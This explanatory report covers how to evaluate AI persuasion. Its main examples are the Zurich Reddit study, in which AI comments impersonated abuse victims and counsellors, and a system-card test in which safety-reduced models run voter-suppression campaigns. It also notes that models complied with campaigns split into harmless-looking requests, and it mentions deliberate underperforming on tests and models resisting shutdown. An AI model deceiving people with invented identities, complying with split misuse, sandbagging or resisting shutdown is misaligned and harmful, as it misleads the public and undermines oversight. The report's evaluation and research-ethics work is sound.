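The lack of visible effects is evidence against strong AI persuasion only if people would probably have noticed it. For influence operations, that depends on which ones investigators catch. Suppose half of all operations are effective, and investigators expose 80% of the ineffective ones but only 20% of the effective ones. Four in five exposed operations would then be ineffective, and the public would underestimate how often operations work.

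There are reasons to suspect such a bias. Linvill thinks that using ChatGPT as a shortcut helped get the Russian operators caught. The groups that Frenkel and colleagues describe ran downloadable models, so OpenAI has no accounts to inspect. The United States also has less capacity to look for influence operations than it did. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the country dismantled much of its work against disinformation, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

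But successful campaigns can also be easier to find, because they attract fact-checkers, journalists and official denials. Warren and Linvill chose stories that were already well documented, so these probably spread further than most of Storm-1516's output. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one, so the claim that brilliant operations go undetected is no better supported than the claim that no such operations exist.

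A persuasive model can also produce poor results when people use it badly. Someone who uses it to write memos, or posts for fake accounts that nobody follows, will get little from its skill at conversation. A campaign that already has people's attention, through a trusted organisation or a popular app, might get much more from the same model.

Campaigns and governments have money, access to strong models and good reason to copy whatever works. If they run many more conversations with voters and still gain little, inexperience is unlikely to be the explanation. So far, few campaigns have tried this, and Tadepalli's figures for live conversations come from only one of them.

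## How to build an evaluation of the whole capability

Most studies measure one stage of influence and hold the others fixed. A real campaign needs every stage to work, so an evaluation of the whole capability has to follow a campaign from the first draft to the action it was meant to produce.

### What the test should specify

The evaluation should give the model a social outcome to achieve instead of a kind of text to produce. A request for a persuasive post about a library tests only writing. If the model is asked to get as many signatures as possible on a petition to keep the library open, within one week and £2,000, it can choose its own method, so the test also covers planning, choosing an audience and answering people who reply. The limits on time and money matter because much of a model's advantage lies in its speed and low cost.

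The AI Village set goals of this kind, but no human team attempted the same task under the same rules. A better test would have three kinds of team: people with their usual tools, people with the model, and the model alone. Suppose they produced these invented results:

| | Usual tools | Model alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the campaign | 20,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
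| Share who opened the petition | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of those who signed | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Signatures | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| Cost per signature | £50 | £33 | £22 |

The final count shows that the model helped, and the results at each stage show where. The model brought in a larger audience and, with people's help, a more interested one, but it did not make people who opened the petition more likely to sign. An evaluator who had paid people to read the petition page would therefore have found no benefit.

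Some residents would have signed without any campaign, so the evaluator also needs similar towns where no team campaigns. A survey several months later would show whether the signers still supported the library. The evaluator should record how often each team lied or used manipulative tactics.

Measuring one stage can change the results of another. In their experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask participants whether they thought their partner was human, because most participants had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. An evaluator can ask a separate group instead.

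### Uplift studies

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, set out how to run uplift studies for harmful tasks. They recommend the same three conditions as in the library example. People in the first condition keep their search engines and other ordinary resources, because taking these away would make the model look more useful than it is. The main score is a ratio:

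*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people with their usual tools

In the library example, *U* is 90/40, or 2.25. A second ratio, for synergy, divides by the better result of the people alone and the model alone. Here it is 90/60, or 1.5, so people and the model achieved more together than either did separately.

Uplift differs from model performance, which in this example is the 60 signatures the model collected alone. A model that argues very well may add little to a campaign that already has skilled staff and a good mailing list. Help with finding the right audience or drafting a plan may add a lot, even if the model argues poorly.

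A persuasion experiment randomly assigns audience members to messages, while an uplift study randomly assigns users to tools. An uplift study of influence has to do both, because otherwise one group of campaigners might get an audience that is easier to persuade.

Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units and can be compared across tasks. It works less well for influence, where the human baseline is often close to zero. Subtracting ten people in each town who would have signed anyway raises *U* from 2.25 to 80/30, or about 2.7, although the gap is still 50 signatures. When the baseline is exactly zero, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. That interpretation makes sense for building a weapon, but in persuasion a baseline of zero may just mean that the campaigners happened to do badly that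 week. An evaluator should therefore report both the difference and the ratio, with a margin of error for each.

What counts as "usual tools" also changes over time. Many campaigners already use AI, so a company that wants to know what its new release adds should let the comparison group use older models. A government that wants to know what AI adds overall needs a comparison group that uses no AI. The two studies could produce very different results for the same model.

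Vaccaro and colleagues suggest eliciting the full capability by varying the factors most likely to raise users' performance: training in how to use the model, software that lets it search or act, more computing time per answer, specialised training of the model, and repeated practice. A single session with a first-time user is weak evidence of what a group can do after working with the model for months.

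One review lists nine public uplift evaluations. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons and one concerns hacking, so none measures influence. Influence should be easier to study safely than weapons or hacking, because a campaign to save a library takes many of the same skills as a malicious campaign. But the harmless campaign is a proxy (a stand-in for the harmful one), and evaluators need evidence that results on the first predict results on the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring a proxy to explain at least a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone relies on it. A library campaign could fail that test if malicious campaigns depend mainly on lies that the library's supporters would never tell.

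### How many people the test needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the persuasion effects of two models on a 100-point scale. The true difference is 2 points, and individual ratings have a standard deviation (*σ*) of 25. With *d* as the difference to detect:

people per group = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²*σ*² / *d*² = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450

The evaluator needs about 4,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the same chance as in the earlier formula for views. At £12 an hour, the approximate rate in the British study of expert persuaders, 15-minute sessions would cost £14,700 before fees.

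Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detection, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That raises the requirement to about 4,060 people per group. Adjusting for people's first ratings, with the 0.8 correlation used earlier, reduces it to about 1,460, or to about 880 if an 80% chance of detection is enough.

Follow-up needs a larger sample because the difference between the models shrinks as the effects fade. If 40% of each effect remains after a month, the models differ by 0.8 points, and detecting that takes about 15,300 people per group without the adjustment. The evaluator must also recruit extra people at the start to allow for dropouts.

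An uplift study needs enough campaigners as well as a large enough audience. If campaigners' persuasion effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two groups of campaigners requires at least 36 per group, however many people each campaigner talks to. Reach needs a separate sample-size calculation, because a few popular items account for most views.

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two models are equally persuasive. With 2,450 people per group, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. If the first model scores 0.5 points higher, the evaluator can rule out a true gap of 2 points in its favour, but not one of 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues advise evaluators to decide beforehand how small a gap must be to count as safe, then test whether the result falls within that limit.

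### Choosing a setting

The evaluator also has to decide where to run the test. Greater realism usually means less control.

| Setting | What it can measure | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | How prompts and training change a model's behaviour, at low cost | How people respond |
| Paid participants | Persuasion effects, compared with human persuaders | Attention, because researchers pay for it |
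| Closed platform with consenting users | How often persuasion comes up in use, what it changes, and whether users notice | Who takes part, how much they use the platform, and what they expect |
| Live platform | Reach, suspicion, moderation and response together | The comparison, because bots, deleted posts and platform rules interfere |

### Simulated people

Simulated people would solve most of the practical problems if they responded like real ones. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested whether they do, using old discussions from r/ChangeMyView on Reddit, where a persuaded poster marks the successful reply with a "delta". The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, in which one reply had earned a delta and the other had not. They asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view.

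The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded. The same persuader could therefore appear strong or weak depending on which model played the audience.

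Using several models would not solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, so a simulated audience might underrate a story like the one about the mother's ring.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise. A poster may never read a good reply, and it is hard to predict what one stranger will find convincing. Simulations can predict averages better than individual responses. Replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility persuaded 57% of the real posters and 66% of the simulated ones. El and Zou's simulated shoppers also had nearly the same overall preference as real people for a trained model's sales pitches. But an evaluator can't know that a simulated average is right without testing some real people.

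Researchers are trying to make simulated listeners more realistic. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that large models by default roughly follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how far evidence should shift a belief. People often depart from it, for instance by giving too much weight to what they already think. The researchers wrote these departures as equations and instructed models to follow them. This worked for large models, but small ones needed extra training. Evaluators can use this method to simulate a more varied audience, but they still have to find out which equation fits the people they care about.

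*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) takes a similar approach to conversation. Its simulated listener breaks each message into claims, updates a stored set of beliefs, and writes a reply that fits those beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports two experiments, the first with a scripted target that always made the rational choice and the second with people in the same role. An evaluator can run a similar pair of experiments to check whether a ranking of persuaders from a simulation holds with human targets.

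Simulation is also a safe way to study how a false belief might spread. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) has one AI agent try to persuade others and tracks how its influence spreads or fades over repeated contact. The results describe networks of AI agents and are not estimates of what would happen among people, but they may matter in their own right as agents interact more often.

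### Paid participants

Experiments with paid participants are the best way to compare a model with human persuaders. In the expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, everyone had consented to take part, and software assigned each participant on arrival to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. The human persuaders were online at the same time as the AI. Participants sometimes had to wait for a person to become free, but the researchers found that the wait did not change the AI's advantage.

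Deliberative polls, in which ordinary people discuss a policy with one another and consider balanced information, can be a useful baseline alongside skilled persuaders. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* compares AI conversations with four such polls, which had 2,460 participants in all. This comparison helps show whether a model moves people further than good information and discussion would, which it could do even if it were less persuasive than an expert debater.

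Neither baseline measures how often people would have such a conversation without being paid. To measure this, researchers have to let people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

### A closed platform with consenting users

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

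The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The researchers also measured the stages in between, which helps explain the gap. They had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter the subject. After five weeks only a third had, so they added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, and the subject had come up in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

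Low exposure does not fully explain the hidden arguments' smaller effect. Among users who received the assigned argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users with more natural openings for the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but did not change their minds more.

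Seven weekly surveys also found no significant effect and no clear growth over time with repetition. This is some of the first direct evidence on whether AI persuasion accumulates, but it concerns occasional brief mentions. Daily conversations on one subject might have a different effect.

Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but they did not send significantly fewer messages during the study. A company that tried this might lose some users later, but the experiment ended too soon to show how many.

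Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their comparison supports this for hidden persuasion, but the tenfold gap does not isolate the effect of realism, because the two treatments also differed in openness, length and timing. The researchers surveyed people straight after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a hidden argument. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, the hidden effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. Surveying people again a month after the open conversation would have made the comparison fairer.

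The setting was still partly artificial. The researchers paid users to hold at least ten conversations a week, and users knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information. The chatbot was also deliberately restrained, and a bolder one might persuade more people or drive them away sooner.

### The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts on r/ChangeMyView to test AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous summary, argues that earlier experiments might not reflect real persuasion because paid participants know researchers are watching.

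The team's software picked out new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and assigned each at random to one of three methods. In the first, models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the team used GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically about 15 minutes later.

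The team commented on 1,061 posts and left out those that were later deleted, which reduced the number to 478:

| Method | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Post only | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Extra training on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised replies ranked above 98% of expert users, defined as those with at least 30 earlier deltas. They did barely better than replies based on the post alone, so profiling people without permission brought little measurable benefit.

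Leaving out more than half the posts could have inflated the results if posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts. If the three groups were equal in size, the AI received about 70 deltas on the 478 remaining posts. Even if it had received none on the discarded posts, its rate would be about 6.6%, more than double the human figure. The AI's advantage is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. The human figure also includes people who wrote hasty replies, whereas the AI submitted the best of 16 attempts.

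Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* notes that the team did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the posters the AI "persuaded" may have been machines. A delta also records only what someone wrote that day, and the team did not ask later whether the change had lasted.

The team reports that no user ever said they suspected an AI had written its comments. But Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters may have reacted to the accounts' behaviour rather than their writing, but a test that asked only human readers would have missed this obstacle.

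#### False identities

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed moderators to release them. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a nationality, in 42.9% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Every claim to have lived through something was false. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked samples of its identity labels, so the percentages may be inexact.

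A member of the team had reviewed every comment to make sure none was harmful, but comments written as invented victims and counsellors passed, as they might pass an output filter. The team's profiling instructions, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, also falsely told the model that users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

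#### Backlash and withdrawal

The team told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted by Retraction Watch, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands.

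The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. According to the university's statement to 404 Media, the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow all the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. Pursuit reports that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the team added personal profiling without seeking new approval.

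The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, promised never to use the data again. Other scientists therefore have a summary and a set of comments but no full paper, and the comments are not labeled by the method that produced them.

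### Whether a responsible test is possible

*Can LLMs Shape Online Discourse?* concludes from cases like this that controlled settings cannot capture what makes the capability dangerous, that live evaluations are unethical, and that the gap "may not have a solution". The claim about controlled settings is too strong, since Velez and colleagues measured exposure, persuasion and users' suspicions over eight weeks with people who had agreed to take part. Whether a live evaluation is unethical depends on what researchers do on the platform.

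*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares such research to medical challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors must use the lowest effective dose, protect third parties, let volunteers leave and show that no other method would answer the question. On a forum, the third parties are everyone else who reads the comments, and people can't leave an experiment they don't know about.

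Sen and colleagues list four conditions under which American rules allow researchers to skip consent. The risk must be minimal, the research must not harm people's rights or welfare, it must be impracticable to do the research with consent, and participants should be told about it afterwards where appropriate. The Zurich team had an argument that their study met the third condition, but it is much harder to argue that secretly profiling people and posing as a rape victim met the first two.

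The most general solution is to get consent in advance. Members of a forum could agree to some comments over the next six months coming from an AI, without being told which. But they may then become more guarded, as people did after Orchinik and Rand's short warning about AI persuasion. An evaluator could estimate this distortion by varying the amount of detail in paid participants' consent forms and comparing the results.

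Using harmless topics and actions reduces the damage if something goes wrong. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) studied social influence on Reddit with accounts that gave other users awards. The researchers stated in the bot's profile that its purpose was to give awards. They did not ask for consent, but an unexpected award is a much smaller imposition than a false story of abuse. The same approach could measure how widely a model's posts about gardening spread, but not how well the model would spread a political lie.

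Debriefing can correct false beliefs when researchers know who took part. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew from the consent form that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy went through a structured correction before leaving. Debriefing is difficult on an open platform. In the Reddit awards study, researchers planned a public post instead of private messages because users were unlikely to remember one interaction. A public post may be enough after an award, but it would not reliably reach everyone who had read a false medical claim.

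Partnerships with platforms and communities would solve several problems. A platform can count views, assign posts at random and contact the people who saw them. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView say they have helped more than a dozen research teams, and the University of Zurich now intends to consult communities before experiments. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest going further by disclosing AI authorship and banning the impersonation of people in debate forums. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also condemn the Zurich study but defend open experiments. But a platform can refuse tests that might embarrass it, so an outside body should help choose the questions.

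With these methods, researchers could measure reach with harmless posts on a live platform, and measure persuasion and suspicion among people who have consented. Multiplying the results would give a rough estimate for a whole campaign. The estimate could be wrong if the people a campaign reaches are harder to persuade than volunteers, and tests on a closed platform can help check this. No responsible test can directly measure how much harm a model could do by lying to people who suspect nothing. Evaluators will have to infer that from safer experiments and from real campaigns that investigators uncover.

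### Whether testing builds better persuaders

A thorough test produces thousands of conversations, each with a record of how much the listener's views changed, which is the data a developer would need to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model in their *Science* study on conversations like these. Better simulated audiences could also be used to train more persuasive models. When Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade varied listeners instead of purely Bayesian ones, the models changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more, although the listeners in that test were also simulated.

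Companies with many users can already learn from their own traffic, as Meta did when it trained a model on advertising clicks. Refusing to test would not stop these companies, and would leave everyone else knowing less about what the companies' models can do. Published conversation data would make more difference to a small group with no users of its own than to these companies.

Evaluators can reduce this risk by restricting access to the data instead of abandoning the test. However, this makes the work harder for others to check, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues published the code and replication materials for their *Science* study. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a compromise in which national AI safety institutes review study plans before data collection and store sensitive material where only approved people can see it. If full elicitation involves training a stronger persuader,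 the evaluator should store that model securely or delete it.

It also matters who keeps the conversations, because a developer that had them could immediately start training a model to be more persuasive. If it received only average scores, it would need about 4,900 new participants each time it wanted to find out which of two versions was 2 points more persuasive.

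## How developers and governments use the results

A test result changes what a developer does only if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. The largest developers publish these decisions in safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company tests for, the level at which each ability calls for extra protection, and what the company will then do. Developers have fairly settled approaches to biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they disagree about how to treat influence.

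### From a test score to a decision

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes how the company works out ways a model could contribute to severe harm and defines the minimum ability this would take, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The company also sets an alert threshold to give warning before a model reaches that level. Before the first public release of a new frontier model, staff test it with the tools and computing power that a determined user might add.

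If a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. A model that has reached the critical level needs safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans, as well as protection against theft. Staff must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it before public release. When judging this risk, Google may consider whether a competitor already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards.

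Most of this depends on the company's own judgement. A review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

OpenAI uses two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. In August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and began monitoring the model whenever it was used with tools. Many research jobs stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much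 computing power as the work being monitored. In September it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

A persuasion score could not have set off anything similar under the framework's 2025 version, because OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

### Where each company puts influence

OpenAI's first framework graded models from low to critical on persuasion, as well as on cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion in April 2025, so no later model could be rated High for it. Recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI abolished the low and medium ratings at the same time, which it said had played no practical part in its work.

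OpenAI's two reasons were that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion does not fit its criteria for the framework. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI referred specifically to this definition of severe harm, but did not explain which criteria persuasion fails.

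OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. The new framework also introduced research categories for abilities that need more study before OpenAI can track them, such as deliberately underperforming in tests, but these categories do not include persuasion either.

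OpenAI has since returned to influence in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The document covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability, with examples, for each of the first three risks, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the *Preparedness Framework* too, but the plans it described concern security, monitoring and alignment.

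Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for this purpose, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later presented the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues as part of the same effort. In the current version, Google DeepMind still marks the level as exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

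Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The tests the company reported under it in September 2026 concern chemical and biological weapons, AI research by models, and the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic covers manipulation in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's law and other regulations. That framework sorts models into tiers for manipulation.

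At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the document that covers manipulation is the one written for regulators. OpenAI removed manipulation from its own framework, then took it up as a systemic risk a year later. Legal pressure is the simplest explanation for that change, though both companies might have kept working on manipulation anyway.

### What the European code requires

Much of the pressure to evaluate models for social influence comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

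According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. In principle, a bad enough result on manipulation could therefore stop a release, just as a bad result on biological weapons could.

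A developer first has to decide what counts as a bad result. Without tiers from OpenAI, a regulator has little to check a model against. The code's opening objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's online edition, state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

### Why the influence thresholds are harder to apply

The table paraphrases how OpenAI and Google define some of their levels.

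| Risk | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives people with only basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm in set scenarios |
| Cyberattacks | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
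| Manipulation | None | Systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding severe harm |

OpenAI's weapons and cyber levels specify what the model has to do, and the weapons level also specifies whom it has to help and what that help is compared with. An evaluator can test for the cyber level by giving a model well-defended software and seeing whether it breaks in. Google's cyber level is much looser. On wording alone, it is hardly more precise than Google's manipulation level, and neither contains a number.

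The bigger difference is that a test result proves less about persuasion than about hacking. A model that breaks into a well-defended system has performed the dangerous act itself, whereas shifting opinions in an experiment is still several steps from severe harm, and there is no agreement on how large a shift would be enough. In the experiments with expert persuaders, unrestricted models moved opinions by 13.9 points, of which 1.9 remained at the follow-up months later. Many people would consider the first figure substantial but not the second. Either could be used to decide whether a model has reached Google's level, and they suggest opposite answers.

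Google also limits the level to changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, that covers a chatbot that talks someone into a bad investment, but it may not cover the Iranian operation that placed articles in news outlets, because the readers never interacted with a model. OpenAI's definition of manipulation includes such operations but has no tiers for a model to reach.

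The comparison group matters too. At every misuse level, Google counts only the harm that a model adds to what people could do without generative AI. Akbulut and colleagues compared Gemini with static information cards. A manipulator without AI might hire people to talk to the targets, so a fair test of added harm would also need to compare the model with skilled human persuaders.

Google recommends the same level of protection against theft for models that reach any of these three levels. But it argues against more expensive security for manipulation because, it says, the harm would develop more slowly and society has ways to defend itself.

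### What the system cards test

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards include a test in which a model runs an entire influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the version in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a simulated social media platform with moderators and opponents who push back. In one scenario, the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from turning out for a candidate. In the other, it looks for and inflames divisions between demographic groups. The score is the average share of 70 success criteria that the model meets in each scenario.

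To measure ability rather than willingness, Anthropic used versions of its models with reduced safety training:

| Scenario | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging voters | 41.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| Inflaming divisions | 34.0% | 33.7% | 42.1% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors but still needed a person to direct most of the work. On its own, it could not effectively manage a network of fake personas or coordinate their posts. The normal version, with its safety training intact, refused both tasks from the start.

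That refusal is reassuring about users who openly ask for voter suppression. It is less informative about users who split a campaign into requests that each look harmless, because the models in the February 2026 audit complied with most requests of that kind.

By September 2026 the test had become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the version without safety training scored in the range for the second manipulation tier. Anthropic reasonably called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test appeared saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to measure further improvement.

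A developer still has to decide what to do with an inconclusive result. OpenAI reports in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. Anthropic was similarly cautious in the card for a new model. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of the company's higher biological threshold, but kept the biological safeguards from the previous release. A company that applied OpenAI's approach to influence would assume that its model had reached the second tier until a test with real people showed otherwise.

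Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 introduced a test that uses longer conversations about election integrity. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8. The test measures how well a model behaves when a user tries to misuse it, so a model can score well however persuasive it is.

Google's experiments and Anthropic's campaign test cover different stages of influence. Google measured changes in real people's beliefs and actions, but the participants were paid and knew they were talking to an AI. Anthropic's test combines writing, getting past moderators and finding an audience in one task, but the whole task is simulated. Neither shows whether real people would choose to read a model's posts or would mistake them for a person's. Combining the results would not solve this, because they come from different models and nobody has shown that Anthropic's simulated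 audience responds like a real one.

### How much developers publish

Testing is useful to outsiders only if developers report it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. It scored the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result in context.

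Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out. Third-party studies, which the researchers found by searching for the seven subjects, apparently did not, because a study of bias alone could not average close to 2.64 with zeros on the other six. The developers' average is also higher than the paper's quarterly averages imply for reports published at release, about 0.56, possibly because it includes reports that developers published later.

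Several large developers now report less about bias and environmental impact than they did for earlier models. This trend is stronger evidence of a problem because the documents being compared are similar. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us".

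Persuasion and manipulation are not among the seven subjects. The researchers deliberately left out effects on people and society that depend on how someone uses a model, so their figures can't show how many developers test for influence. But the interview is consistent with practice at OpenAI and Anthropic, which include manipulation in the documents that regulation requires.

### Whether influence belongs among the most severe risks

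OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion has a reasonable defence. A framework for catastrophes is meant for harm that people cannot undo, such as the release of a new pathogen. Opinions can change back, opponents can reply, and most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. It is hard to imagine a realistic propaganda campaign that would meet even the lower bar in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

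Enforcement after release also lets investigators examine who is using the model and for what, which no earlier test can do. Anthropic disrupted influence operations and six other kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. With one exception, none of the cases involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, so a threshold that held back only the strongest models would have done little to prevent the others. But the operators' use of weaker models may partly reflect which models they could get, and it does not show that stronger ones would have been useless to them.

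Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk category. Critics of the change worry that, in the meantime, only usage policies will apply, and these forbid certain uses but do not require anyone to measure what a model can do before release. Content filters let polite, persuasive text through, and the framework for catastrophes does not cover a campaign that kills nobody.

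Those policies also depend on the developer noticing violations, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that manipulation is hard to detect. Developers cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is their only chance to act.

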